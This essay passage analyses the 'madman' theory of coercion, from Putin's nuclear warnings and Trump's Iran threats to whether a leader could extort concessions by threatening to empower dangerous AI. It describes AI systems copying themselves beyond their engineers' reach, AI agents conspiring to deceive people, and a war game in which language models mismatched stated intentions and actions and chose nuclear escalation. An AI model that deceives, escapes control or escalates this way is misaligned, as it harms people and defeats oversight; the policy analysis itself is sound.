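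Canada's later conduct supports them better. Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, recounts that Canada walked out of trade talks in August 2026 and announced its own tariffs in reply to 50% American tariffs. Canada depends heavily on the American market, so American economic strength alone should have made it give in. But Trump had also called for annexing the country, and his demands extended to the status of the French language, so for Canada L was very large and the assurance very weak.

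### Putin's nuclear warnings over Ukraine

Vladimir Putin used nuclear threats mainly for deterrence. When he invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. On 21 September, as his army was losing ground, he said he would use every available means to defend Russian territory and that this was not a bluff. He wanted Western governments to stay out of the war and stop arming Ukraine.

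They stayed out of the fighting, but they gradually sent most of the weapons that they had at first refused.

| Decision | What Western governments held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighter jets** | The United States rejected a plan to pass on Polish MiG-29s in March 2022 | Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s in spring 2023, and the first F-16s had arrived by August 2024 |
| **Battle tanks** | Germany withheld its Leopard 2 tanks throughout 2022 | Germany and the United States agreed to send tanks in January 2023 |
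| **ATACMS missiles** | President Biden refused to send them in 2022 | Ukraine first fired a shorter-range version in October 2023 and received the longer-range one in spring 2024 |
| **ATACMS strikes inside Russia** | Biden refused permission until late 2024 | He gave it in November 2024 |
| **A no-fly zone or NATO combat troops** | Biden ruled out both in March 2022 | He never agreed to either |

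The argument that Putin's warnings worked depends on the middle column. Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war, and in July 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, cited the same fear as a reason for refusing to send long-range missiles. A delay of a year or two mattered because it gave Russia time to fortify its lines and move aircraft and depots out of range.

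But fear of Putin was only one reason for the delay. American officials also worried about running short of ATACMS, and Ukrainian pilots needed months of training to fly F-16s. Western leaders also didn't have to think Putin was mad to be cautious. A no-fly zone would have required NATO pilots to shoot down Russian planes, and any sensible government would hesitate to do that to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

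Putin's threats became less believable as Ukraine and its allies did things he had warned against. On 30 September 2022 he declared four Ukrainian regions to be part of Russia, and six weeks later Ukraine recaptured Kherson, the capital of one of them. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region. Putin did not use a nuclear weapon either time. McManus told Chakraborty that Putin had acquired a madman image by invading Ukraine, and that it "faded a bit" when the invasion stalled and he still didn't use nuclear weapons.

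Like Khrushchev, Putin responded with more dramatic signals. In November 2024, after Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia, Putin approved a nuclear doctrine that let Russia treat an attack by a non-nuclear country as a joint attack if a nuclear power supported it. Two days later he fired the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the city of Dnipro. This one carried none, and Ukraine continued its strikes into Russia.

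Putin's reputation had not worn out completely. In October 2025, the day after a phone call with him, Trump declined to give Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles. Trump cited the danger of escalation, but he also said the United States needed the missiles itself. As with Biden's delays, we can't tell how much Putin influenced the decision.

### The threat to destroy a civilization

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired missiles at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. On 6 March Trump said he would accept only "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER". Over the next month he repeatedly set deadlines for Iran and extended them.

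He then threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants unless it reopened the strait by the evening of 7 April. That morning he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". Less than two hours before the deadline he announced a two-week ceasefire, which Pakistan's prime minister had asked for. *Trump agrees 2-week ceasefire* (Mroue, Gambrell and Magdy, 2026) reports that he made it conditional on the "COMPLETE, IMMEDIATE, and SAFE OPENING" of the strait. He also accepted Iran's ten-point peace plan as a "workable" basis for talks.

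Reuters' *Trump says he has agreed to two-week ceasefire with Iran* (2026) described the announcement as the latest example of Trump backing down from severe threats. Iranian state television called it a "humiliating retreat". But Iran also changed its position, accepting a two-week pause after rejecting a 45-day ceasefire because it wanted a permanent end to the war.

Neither this ceasefire nor the broader agreement that followed in June lasted.

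| | What Iran agreed to | What the United States agreed to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceasefire, 7 April** | Stop fighting and open the strait for two weeks | Suspend the bombing and negotiate | Iran went on restricting ships, talks failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports on 13 April |
| **Islamabad memorandum, 17 June** | Clear mines, let ships through for 60 days, dilute its highly enriched uranium | End the blockade, waive sanctions, let Iran sell oil, start work on a reconstruction package | Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the blockade returned on 14 July |

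Trump extended the two-week April ceasefire on 21 April, although Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz again hours after both governments announced its reopening, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *As a Strait of Hormuz Standoff Grows*.

The June terms were far from unconditional surrender. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called Iran's immediate freedom to sell oil "a major concession from Washington". The uranium clause would have been a gain for Trump, but the memorandum left the future of Iran's nuclear program to later talks. The two governments soon clashed over who controlled the strait. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) recounts that Iran attacked commercial ships there and the United States retaliated with two rounds of strikes. In mid-July, Iran said that American violations had freed it from the memorandum.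 The 60 days ended in August without a final agreement.

### From threats to a blockade

In late August the Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a sanctions campaign meant to force Iran to reopen the strait. Iran's president said on 1 September that he would return to the June terms if Washington did. But the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful force in the country, wanted control of the strait and payment for war damage, according to Business Standard's *Iran's president says Iran would return to ceasefire agreement if US does*.

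On 23 November Trump threatened to resume strikes from January 2027 if there was no deal. But on 1 December he said, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form." The same day, Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened that if Iran could not export oil through the Gulf, "nobody else can export oil either". IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Iran had offered to reopen the strait within two days if Washington met seven conditions, including an end to the blockade. Qatar said all the parties were still in contact.

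American officials said the pressure was working. In CBS updates carried by Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026), Bessent claimed the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade in 100 days and driven its currency to a record low. Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no reason for military action while Iran's economy was getting worse every week. Trump said more oil was passing through the strait than before the war. But IBTimes UK reported that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, roughly 80% of the prewar level, and that only two-thirds of that went through the strait, in convoys under American protection.

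A blockade can hurt Iran whether or not anyone thinks Trump is mad. If it eventually works, it will be a success of ordinary compellence, like Truman's cut in supplies to de Gaulle. Trump's remark of 1 December also weakened the blockade as a bargaining tool, because Iran gains nothing by complying if no agreement would end it.

### Did the threats against Iran work?

The best case that the threats worked concerns the night of 7 April. David Sanger of *The New York Times* called the ceasefire a "down-to-the-wire tactical victory" that gave Trump a way out he had wanted for weeks, though Sanger added that it settled none of the issues behind the war. The analyst Nate Silver thought being plausibly irrational probably helped Trump, since people would have read the same words differently from another president. But Silver wasn't sure whether Iran or Trump had backed down.

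Both men appear in *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory*, an essay by their critic Drezner, who asks what the victory was. The strait had been open before the war, so even full compliance would only have reopened it. Oil executives were already complaining to the White House that Iran might charge tolls there. Drezner also quotes the writer David Frum, who thinks foreign leaders see Trump as detached from reality but expect him to back down, because he has "every quality of the madman except indifference to pain."

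Frum's description fits a leader who has lost his reputation for indifference to disaster but is still seen as unpredictable. After years of withdrawn threats, from "fire and fury" to the tariffs, Trump could still frighten people. The journalist Garrett Graff put the chance that he would at some point use a nuclear weapon against Iran at around 3%, which is high enough to justify a substantial concession that removes the danger. It is also high enough to be alarming if leaders make a habit of such threats, because if each crisis carried a 3% risk, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in ten crises would be about 26%.

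Iran had several reasons to hold out anyway. The Defense News commentary points out that the United States had fired about 850 of its 3,100 Tomahawks in just over four weeks and makes only about 90 a year, and that Trump's threat had angered the American public, including his own supporters. Drezner adds that the strategy works badly against a government willing to escalate and bear economic pain. Iran's leaders also distrusted Trump because the United States had twice bombed Iran during negotiations, so complying could not remove the risk of being bombed again.

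McManus's assessment in April 2026 was more mixed. She thought Trump's conduct could make him seem both unpredictable and extreme, and that he had cultivated more of a madman image than most leaders. Such an image may help in a crisis, but she thought doubts about his commitment to peace might partly explain why Iran had been slow to negotiate. She also expected other countries to see the United States as a less reliable partner. Her worry about commitments mostly proved right over the following months, though Iran broke its promises too. By October the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders saw almost no way for Trump's Iran policy to succeed, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Two Choices in Iran* (2026).

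Saunders had also asked another scholar, Zeitzoff, why a president fighting Iran amid rising prices would start a trade war with Canada, and whether such conduct refutes theories that assume rational leaders. Zeitzoff replied that the theories still hold and that the problem is measuring what leaders want. Researchers usually assume that leaders want money and power because those aims are the easiest to estimate. Leaders also care about status, grievances, reputation and legacy, which are much harder to quantify. A threat that wins no concession may still give a leader something he wants, such as attention or the satisfaction of humiliating a rival.

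This is a fair warning against calling Trump irrational just because his policies lose him money and votes. But it makes success harder to judge, because a defender can always say a failed threat served some unmeasured aim. Zeitzoff himself faults older psychological studies of leaders for making untestable predictions. Judged by Trump's stated demands, the threats against Iran had brought him a short ceasefire and an agreement that broke down within a month. Officials in Tehran have the same problem as the scholars. If they can't tell how much Trump cares about the strait, the uranium or being seen to win, they won't know which concession would satisfy him.

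## Whether willingness to empower dangerous AI could give leverage

Nixon, Khrushchev, Putin and the Kims threatened other countries with weapons, and Trump has made threats involving both weapons and tariffs. There is no established case of a leader threatening to empower dangerous AI unless given a concession. Evidence about whether such a threat would work has to come from the older cases, experiments on nuclear threats, and mathematical models of technology races.

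The threat could take several forms. A leader could let his country's developers race to build ever more capable systems without safeguards or testing, and offer to stop only if rivals gave him something, such as access to better computer chips. He could hand military command to a system that his own engineers consider unreliable, for instance by letting it decide when to fire missiles. Or he could give an unreliable system wide access to power grids, banks and computer networks, where it could do great harm if it stopped following instructions.

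| Threat | What a rival could see | When the harm would come | What the leader could undo after a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear strike** | Bombers, submarines, alerts | Within hours of the order | Everything, until he fires |
| **Racing without safeguards** | Data centers, spending, canceled safety rules | After months or years, if at all | Future work, but not what his developers have learned |
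| **Handing over military command** | Announcements and exercises, but not the software | In the next crisis or false alarm | The handover, if the system has not yet acted |
| **Giving wide access** | Very little | At any time, or never | Possibly nothing, if the system has copied itself elsewhere |

These threats work only if the target believes that the harm is real, that the leader would accept it, and that giving in would prevent it. Nuclear threats easily meet the first condition but often fail the other two, while threats to empower dangerous AI have trouble meeting any of the three.

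### Disagreement about the harm

Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, but experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, has dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought Amodei's proposal looked like an attempt to hold back newer competitors.

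The target of an AI threat therefore has to estimate both the chance that the leader will empower the system and the chance that the system will then cause a disaster. Suppose a government would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000 in the disaster, so that it should concede if the overall risk is above 1%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader will carry out his threat. If it thinks an empowered system would have a 10% chance of causing the disaster, the overall risk is 2% and it should concede. If it puts that chance at only 1%, the overall risk is 0.2% and it should refuse. Seeming madder raises only the first estimate, so in the second case, even if the government were certain that the leader would carry out his threat, the risk would only just reach the 1% threshold.

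The governments most exposed to this kind of blackmail are therefore the ones that take the dangers of AI most seriously. To frighten the others, a leader would have to persuade them that his own system is uncontrollable, and his generals and voters would hear him. He also couldn't easily prove it. A government can explode a nuclear weapon in a desert to show that it works, but a demonstration would show that an AI system is uncontrollable only if the leader's engineers couldn't switch it off, and then it might cause the disaster he was threatening. Accidents elsewhere could help make his claim believable. The Straits Times article mentions a series of hacks in 2026 in which AI agents showed that they could conspire to deceive people.

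### Leaders who doubt the danger

A leader who abandons AI safeguards may be indifferent to catastrophe, or he may think that none will happen. Other governments can't tell which from his actions, because in either case he cancels the safety tests and keeps building. By contrast, if a leader threatens nuclear war over a border dispute, other governments may think he is bluffing or mad, but they won't suppose he thinks nuclear weapons are harmless.

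A leader who doubts that AI is dangerous can credibly threaten to empower it, but the threat gives him little leverage. He expects AI to make his country rich and strong, so he will probably go ahead whatever his rivals do. Suppose they think he is 90% likely to empower a dangerous system if they refuse his demands and 85% likely if they agree. Agreeing then reduces the chance by only five percentage points. If they think the system would have a one in ten chance of causing a disaster, agreeing reduces the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. A government that fears the system may well consider him extremely dangerous and still see little reason to give in to his demands.

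Donald Trump's public remarks about AI show how hard it is to tell these attitudes apart. On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI with other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. He also said he would rather not work with China on AI, "because we're leading by a lot".

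The simplest reading is that Trump doesn't believe in the danger. On 14 September he phoned in to a conference and said that robots would not take over the world. Chinese officials might instead conclude that he sees some danger but is more afraid of losing to China. He said that month that "whoever wins AI wins", and Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology. A more suspicious official who remembered his threat in April to destroy a civilization might think that he doesn't mind the risk, or that he wants Beijing to believe he doesn't.

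The remarks give this last reading little support. Trump was telling everyone that there was nothing to fear, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to frighten Beijing. He also made no demand that China could have met in exchange for his slowing AI development. But Chinese officials who took the darker view might still speed up their own AI projects, even without a threat from Trump.

### Whether the leader could take the risk back

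Nixon could end the extra risk from his 1969 nuclear alert by ordering the bombers to land. Brinkmanship depends on this ability, because an opponent who gives way expects the risk to fall again.

A leader who has given a dangerous AI system wide access may be unable to end the danger in return for a concession. If the system has copied itself onto machines that his engineers can't find, even a sincere order to shut it down may not end the danger. Before he gives the system access, he can promise to hold back, but his rivals may not believe a threat that he has only stated. A leader with nuclear missiles has a similar problem, but he can show that he is serious by moving bombers and submarines, and then move them back.

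Racing without safeguards is easier to stop than to reverse. The leader can close a laboratory, but the people who worked there still know how to build the system, and somebody may have kept a copy. Rivals would also struggle to check that he had stopped, because satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether a data center is training a dangerous system or running a harmless one. Military command is the easiest of the three to take back, as long as the system hasn't yet fired anything and the officers it replaced are still available.

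### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

The experiments closest to a threat to empower dangerous AI concern nuclear weapons that a computer would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether a leader can irrevocably commit to a threat by handing the launch decision to a computer, whose decision wouldn't depend on how terrible the war would be unless somebody had programmed it to.

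They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft there, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its sensors detected a NATO attack. Most respondents read only one version, but the members of Parliament (MPs) in the final experiment read both, in random order.

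Making the threat explicit had a large effect even without automation. In the first experiment, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. The table shows the further effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
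|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO defies Putin** | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (39.1%, against 38.5%) |
| **Less willingness to defy Putin** | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Accidental nuclear use seems likelier even if NATO complies** | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (28.2%, against 26.3%) |

Respondents in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two experiments left that sentence out because a real system might include an override. This omission may explain why the effects on the public were less consistent in the second experiment.

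The accident question is the most useful one for judging AI threats, because it measures the danger that remains if the target complies. In the first experiment, automation raised this danger about as much as it raised the danger of resisting, so complying reduced the danger by no more than it did without automation. The MPs' answers were similar. On average, they thought compliance would lower the risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if Putin kept control and by about 11 if the computer had it. A government that weighed the risk of complying against the risk of resisting would therefore have no more reason to give in if the computer had control than if Putin did.

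But the MPs were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology that nobody can reason with, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. Both explanations would apply at least as well to dangerous AI, which is newer and harder to understand than an automatic launch system. This result is the best experimental evidence that an AI threat could win concessions.

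The scenario was still more favorable to coercion than a real case would be. It said that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on, whereas a real target would be less sure. More importantly, the imagined system does what Putin told it to do, which is to fire if NATO attacks and otherwise leave Britain alone. A doomsday machine is useful for coercion only if it is reliable in this way. A system that its operators can't direct might fire unprovoked or fail to fire when provoked.

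Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, did not go as far as the imagined system. It passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who had to take the last step.

### AI models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

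Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back off. Opponents reduced their level of aggression after 25% of the 268 such moves, and after only 18% of those that involved at least tactical nuclear weapons. They typically escalated instead. No model chose any of the eight conceding options, even when it was losing badly.

Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with almost three-quarters of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude. In its written reasoning, it described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". It was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. It won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude won 8.

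These results look bad for the madman strategy, but they are weak evidence about human leaders. There were only twelve games, and Gemini may have lost for other reasons. The instructions also described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable, so the idea didn't come entirely from the models. No model ever made a concession, so the games could not have shown the madman strategy winning concessions.

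The games are more useful as evidence of how an AI might behave if a leader gave it command. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost to the other models every time. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Anyone who had watched it only in calm conditions, including its owner, would have struggled to predict what it would do in a crisis.

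A leader who gave such a system control of his missiles might well frighten his neighbors. But he would find it hard to promise that the system would hold its fire if they gave in, because he wouldn't know whether it would. Newer models may behave differently, and a military would presumably test a system more thoroughly than this before relying on it. But if the tests showed it was reliable, it would no longer be the dangerous AI that the threat requires.

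### What race models suggest

Nobody has run an experiment on racing without safeguards, but several researchers have modeled it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most relevant early model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it fails to, everyone suffers a disaster.

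A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. The team behind can win only if its safety level is at least 0.2 lower than the leader's. Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the team behind has an enmity of 0.5, so a rival's success is worth 0.5 to it and its own is worth 1. If it overtakes, it has a 20% chance of success, for an expected value of 0.2. If it doesn't, the leader has a 40% chance of success, which also gives the team behind an expected value of 0.2. It has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader took any more care. The leader's safety level is therefore the capability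 gap divided by enmity, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If the leader of the trailing country convinces everyone that he would hate to lose, so that his enmity seems to be 1, the leading team's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. This gains him nothing, because his rival stays ahead by taking fewer precautions. Seeming to hate his rival even more wouldn't help, because at an enmity of 1 the trailing team already takes no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although that is how a madman strategist would most like to appear.

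The teams in this model can't bargain, which is a serious omission for this question. If they could, the posture might win a very large concession. Suppose the leading team's enmity is 0.5. If it races against the rival who seems to hate losing, it has a 20% chance of success and an expected payoff of 0.2. If it dropped out and the rival took every precaution, it would get 0.5. It should therefore drop out as long as it thinks the rival's AI would have more than a 40% chance of being safe. But the rival would have trouble convincing the team that he will be careful, because he has spent months convincing everyone that he doesn't mind a disaster.

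A leader who wants others to fear his AI also has to show them what it can do, and in this model, showing them raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, countries can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A country that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. If it is very hostile and not far behind, it cuts corners and gambles, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A rival who believed the model might therefore share its knowledge with a country that seemed ready to gamble, which would be another way for the posture to give leverage. But in the same model,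 making a technology safer can backfire, because countries may then use more dangerous versions of it than they would have risked before. The rival could lose some or all of the safety it hoped to gain.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If leaders believe a small lead matters this much in AI, they will be reluctant to drop out or share knowledge, however frightening a rival seems, because even a small concession could lose them the race.

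These models all describe a single race with a clear winner, but real competition over AI may never produce a clear winner. They are better at showing what a worried rival might do than how likely he is to do it. A racing leader hopes that his rivals will make concessions to get him to slow down, but they may be more inclined to speed up.

### Sabotage instead of concession

Rivals could also try to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, and major powers already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's most destabilizing projects. If each power expects sabotage, it may decide not to start such a project. The three compare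 this with nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

If they are right, racing without safeguards is a poor way to extort concessions. Suppose a government thinks a reckless rival's project carries a 2% risk of a disaster in which it would lose 1,000, so its expected loss is 20. It would be willing to concede 10 to end the risk. But if a cyberattack would cut the risk to 0.2% and add an expected loss of 5 from retaliation, the government's total expected loss would be 7, so it should sabotage the project instead of conceding. The more convincingly the rival plays the madman, the stronger the reason for sabotage becomes, whereas Nixon did not have to worry that seeming unstable would lead the Soviets to quietly disable his bombers.

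Relying on sabotage has several problems. The saboteur has to know where the project is and how far along it is, and the leader can hide it or spread it over many data centers. The leader can also keep copies of the software, so an attack may only delay him. If he has nuclear weapons and really is reckless, he may retaliate with more than a cyberattack, and the expected loss of 5 is far too low. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, while a saboteur has to act before the dangerous system is finished. The saboteur therefore has a reason to strike early on uncertain evidence, and the leader has a reason to hurry.

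These objections make sabotage less attractive against a well-hidden project in a nuclear-armed country. But a leader who wants to use the project as a threat needs his rivals to know that it exists and is dangerous, and the more he tells them, the easier it is for them to attack it.

### When such a threat might work

A threat to empower dangerous AI is most likely to work when the leader threatens one specific step he hasn't yet taken and asks for little in return. Suppose the leader of a weak country fears a surprise attack. He says that next month he will give an untested AI system control of his missiles unless his neighbor moves its troops back from the border. The neighbor sees a plausible motive, since the system might fire even if an attack had killed the leader and his generals, and sees that moving the troops back would weaken that motive. Because the system isn't connected yet,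 the leader can keep his side of the deal by leaving it disconnected.

This can succeed even if the neighbor thinks war is unlikely. If the neighbor would lose 10 units by moving its troops and 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should comply when doing so removes a risk of war above 1%. A 5% chance that the leader will connect the system and a 30% chance that the system will then start a war give a 1.5% risk, which is enough. The British MPs' reluctance to defy a computer suggests that some politicians might comply even when the expected losses gave them less reason to.

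But this success is small and owes little to madness. The leader needs to convince his neighbor that he is frightened and that his engineers are not very good, which a sane leader could also do. His demand is also defensive and has an obvious stopping point, like the threats that McManus expects to benefit from situational madness.

### Why larger demands would probably fail

Opponents would have more reason to refuse a leader who wanted more if he threatened to empower dangerous AI than if he threatened to use nuclear weapons. Firing a nuclear missile brings him almost no benefit, so if they give him what he wants, he has every reason not to fire. But empowering an AI system may bring him money, military strength and a lead over his rivals, even if he knows it is dangerous, so he would still be tempted to do it after they gave in.

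The concession may even make the danger worse, because a leader in an AI race would most want chips, data and technical knowledge, which would help him build a more capable system. Suppose he promises to restore his safeguards if a rival sells him advanced chips. The rival puts the risk of disaster at 4% if it refuses. It thinks selling would lower the risk only to 3.5%, because he might break his promise and would then have a stronger system. If the rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the half-point reduction is worth 5 to it. If it would lose 10 by selling the chips, it should refuse, even though it believes that he is reckless and that his AI could cause a catastrophe.

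## How a pretended willingness could end in actual release

A leader who only pretends to be willing to empower dangerous AI plans to stop before any system gets loose, but he may fail for a reason Schelling gave when he explained how nuclear threats could work. In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a threatener doesn't have to claim that he would choose disaster. He can create a situation in which an accident, a misunderstanding or a subordinate's mistake might cause disaster whatever he chooses. In one of Schelling's examples, a man in a rowing boat says he will tip it over and drown both passengers unless the other one rows. Nobody would believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other passenger may well pick up the oars, because the boat could tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

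Rocking a boat works as a threat only if the boat could really tip. The man rocking it gets his leverage from a risk that he runs himself, and he can get more only by rocking harder.

A leader who pretends to be mad wants his target to see a large risk when the real one is zero. But easy, safe acts are weak evidence of madness, so a pretender who wants to be believed will probably end up doing something dangerous. Suppose the target would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000 in a disaster, so it takes a 1% risk of disaster to make it concede. If the leader has to take a step that really carries that risk, and he would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, his expected loss from the step is 10, the same amount the target would lose by conceding. He gains only if he values the concession more than the target does, minds the disaster less, or can make the target overestimate the risk.

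### Powell's models of power and risk

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a game-theoretic model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988). Two states take turns bargaining, and a state that doesn't want to give in can raise the risk of disaster. A state's resolve is the largest risk it would run before giving in, and neither state knows the other's. This uncertainty keeps the crisis going, because if both knew which of them would tolerate less risk, that state would give in at the start.

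For example, suppose a leader would gain 10 if his opponent gave in and lose 1,000 in a disaster, and his next step adds a 0.5% risk of disaster. That risk is an expected loss of 5, so the step is worth taking only if he thinks it is more than about 50% likely to make his opponent give in. If the opponent holds out, the leader learns that his opponent is probably more resolved than he thought, which makes another step of the same size a worse bet. Each step he takes adds a real chance of disaster, even though he never wants one.

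Military strength plays almost no part in this kind of model, but Powell (2015) added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*. In his model, a challenger can bring more force to a dispute, which puts more pressure on the defender but also increases the risk that the fighting escalates out of control. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Powell also found that when extra force adds a lot of risk, states fight large conflicts less often and small ones more often.

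This trade-off would be very steep for dangerous AI, because a more capable system with wider access would frighten rivals more but be harder to recall. If Powell's result applies here, leaders would mostly avoid the largest steps and take small ones, such as dropping one safeguard or connecting the system to one network. That is somewhat reassuring about any one step. But the states in Powell's model know how much risk each step adds, whereas a leader whose engineers don't understand the system might take a 3% risk believing it was 0.5%.

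*Threading the Needle*, a 2025 study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, suggests that to escape the trade-off, a challenger needs a limited military option that can succeed while keeping escalation below the level the challenger wants to avoid. Dangerous AI can't provide such an option because its operators can't reliably keep it within limits.

### Preparations that go wrong

A leader who wants rivals to take his threat seriously might switch off some of an AI's safeguards, connect it to a military network or stage a demonstration. Any of these could release the AI by mistake. An engineer might forget to close a connection that was supposed to last an afternoon, or the copy in the demonstration might have more access than anyone realized.

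In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. Later events showed some of the ways it could. On 9 November 1979, when nobody was trying to frighten the Soviets, an error fed a simulated Soviet missile attack into the computers used to warn American commanders of real attacks, and fighter planes took off in response. Nixon's alert ten years earlier carried a similar danger because it overlapped with an exercise in which officials sent one another mock nuclear orders.

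Officers ended the 1979 alarm within minutes by checking the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. An AI project would need a similar check that doesn't depend on the system's own reports, and a way to physically disconnect the system. The safest demonstration would use a copy with no outside connections. But a rival who learned about these precautions would be less frightened, so the leader has a reason to skip them, or at least keep them secret.

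### Subordinates who take the pretense for an order

A pretense is easier to keep up if few people know about it, but then everyone else has to treat the leader's words as sincere. In December 1170, Henry II of England raged about Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, in front of his court. Four of his knights rode to Canterbury and killed Becket, apparently without Henry's order.

Subordinates in nuclear powers have also acted without authorization. On 27 October 1962, while Kennedy and Khrushchev were looking for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. They expected an American attack and thought they were doing their job. Kennedy chose not to retaliate immediately, although his advisers had planned to bomb the missile site if a U-2 was shot down.

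In an AI crisis, the subordinate might be an engineer whose minister has told him to get a system ready for "full operational authority". He could reasonably conclude that he should give the system that authority. A general who had often heard the leader say that he would rather risk everything than lose might do the same if he lost contact with the capital.

The leader could prevent most such mistakes by requiring a specific written order and a second person's approval before anyone gives the system new access. He could also tell his senior officials that he is bluffing, but any of them could leak this to a newspaper, which would end the pretense.

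### A bluff that someone calls

In September 1962, before he knew that Soviet nuclear missiles were on their way to Cuba, Kennedy warned publicly that such weapons there would raise the gravest issues. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. When the missiles were found in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would make the Soviets bolder. Kennedy had made a threat he didn't expect to have to carry out, and it helped push him into the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, even though he wasn't pretending to be mad.

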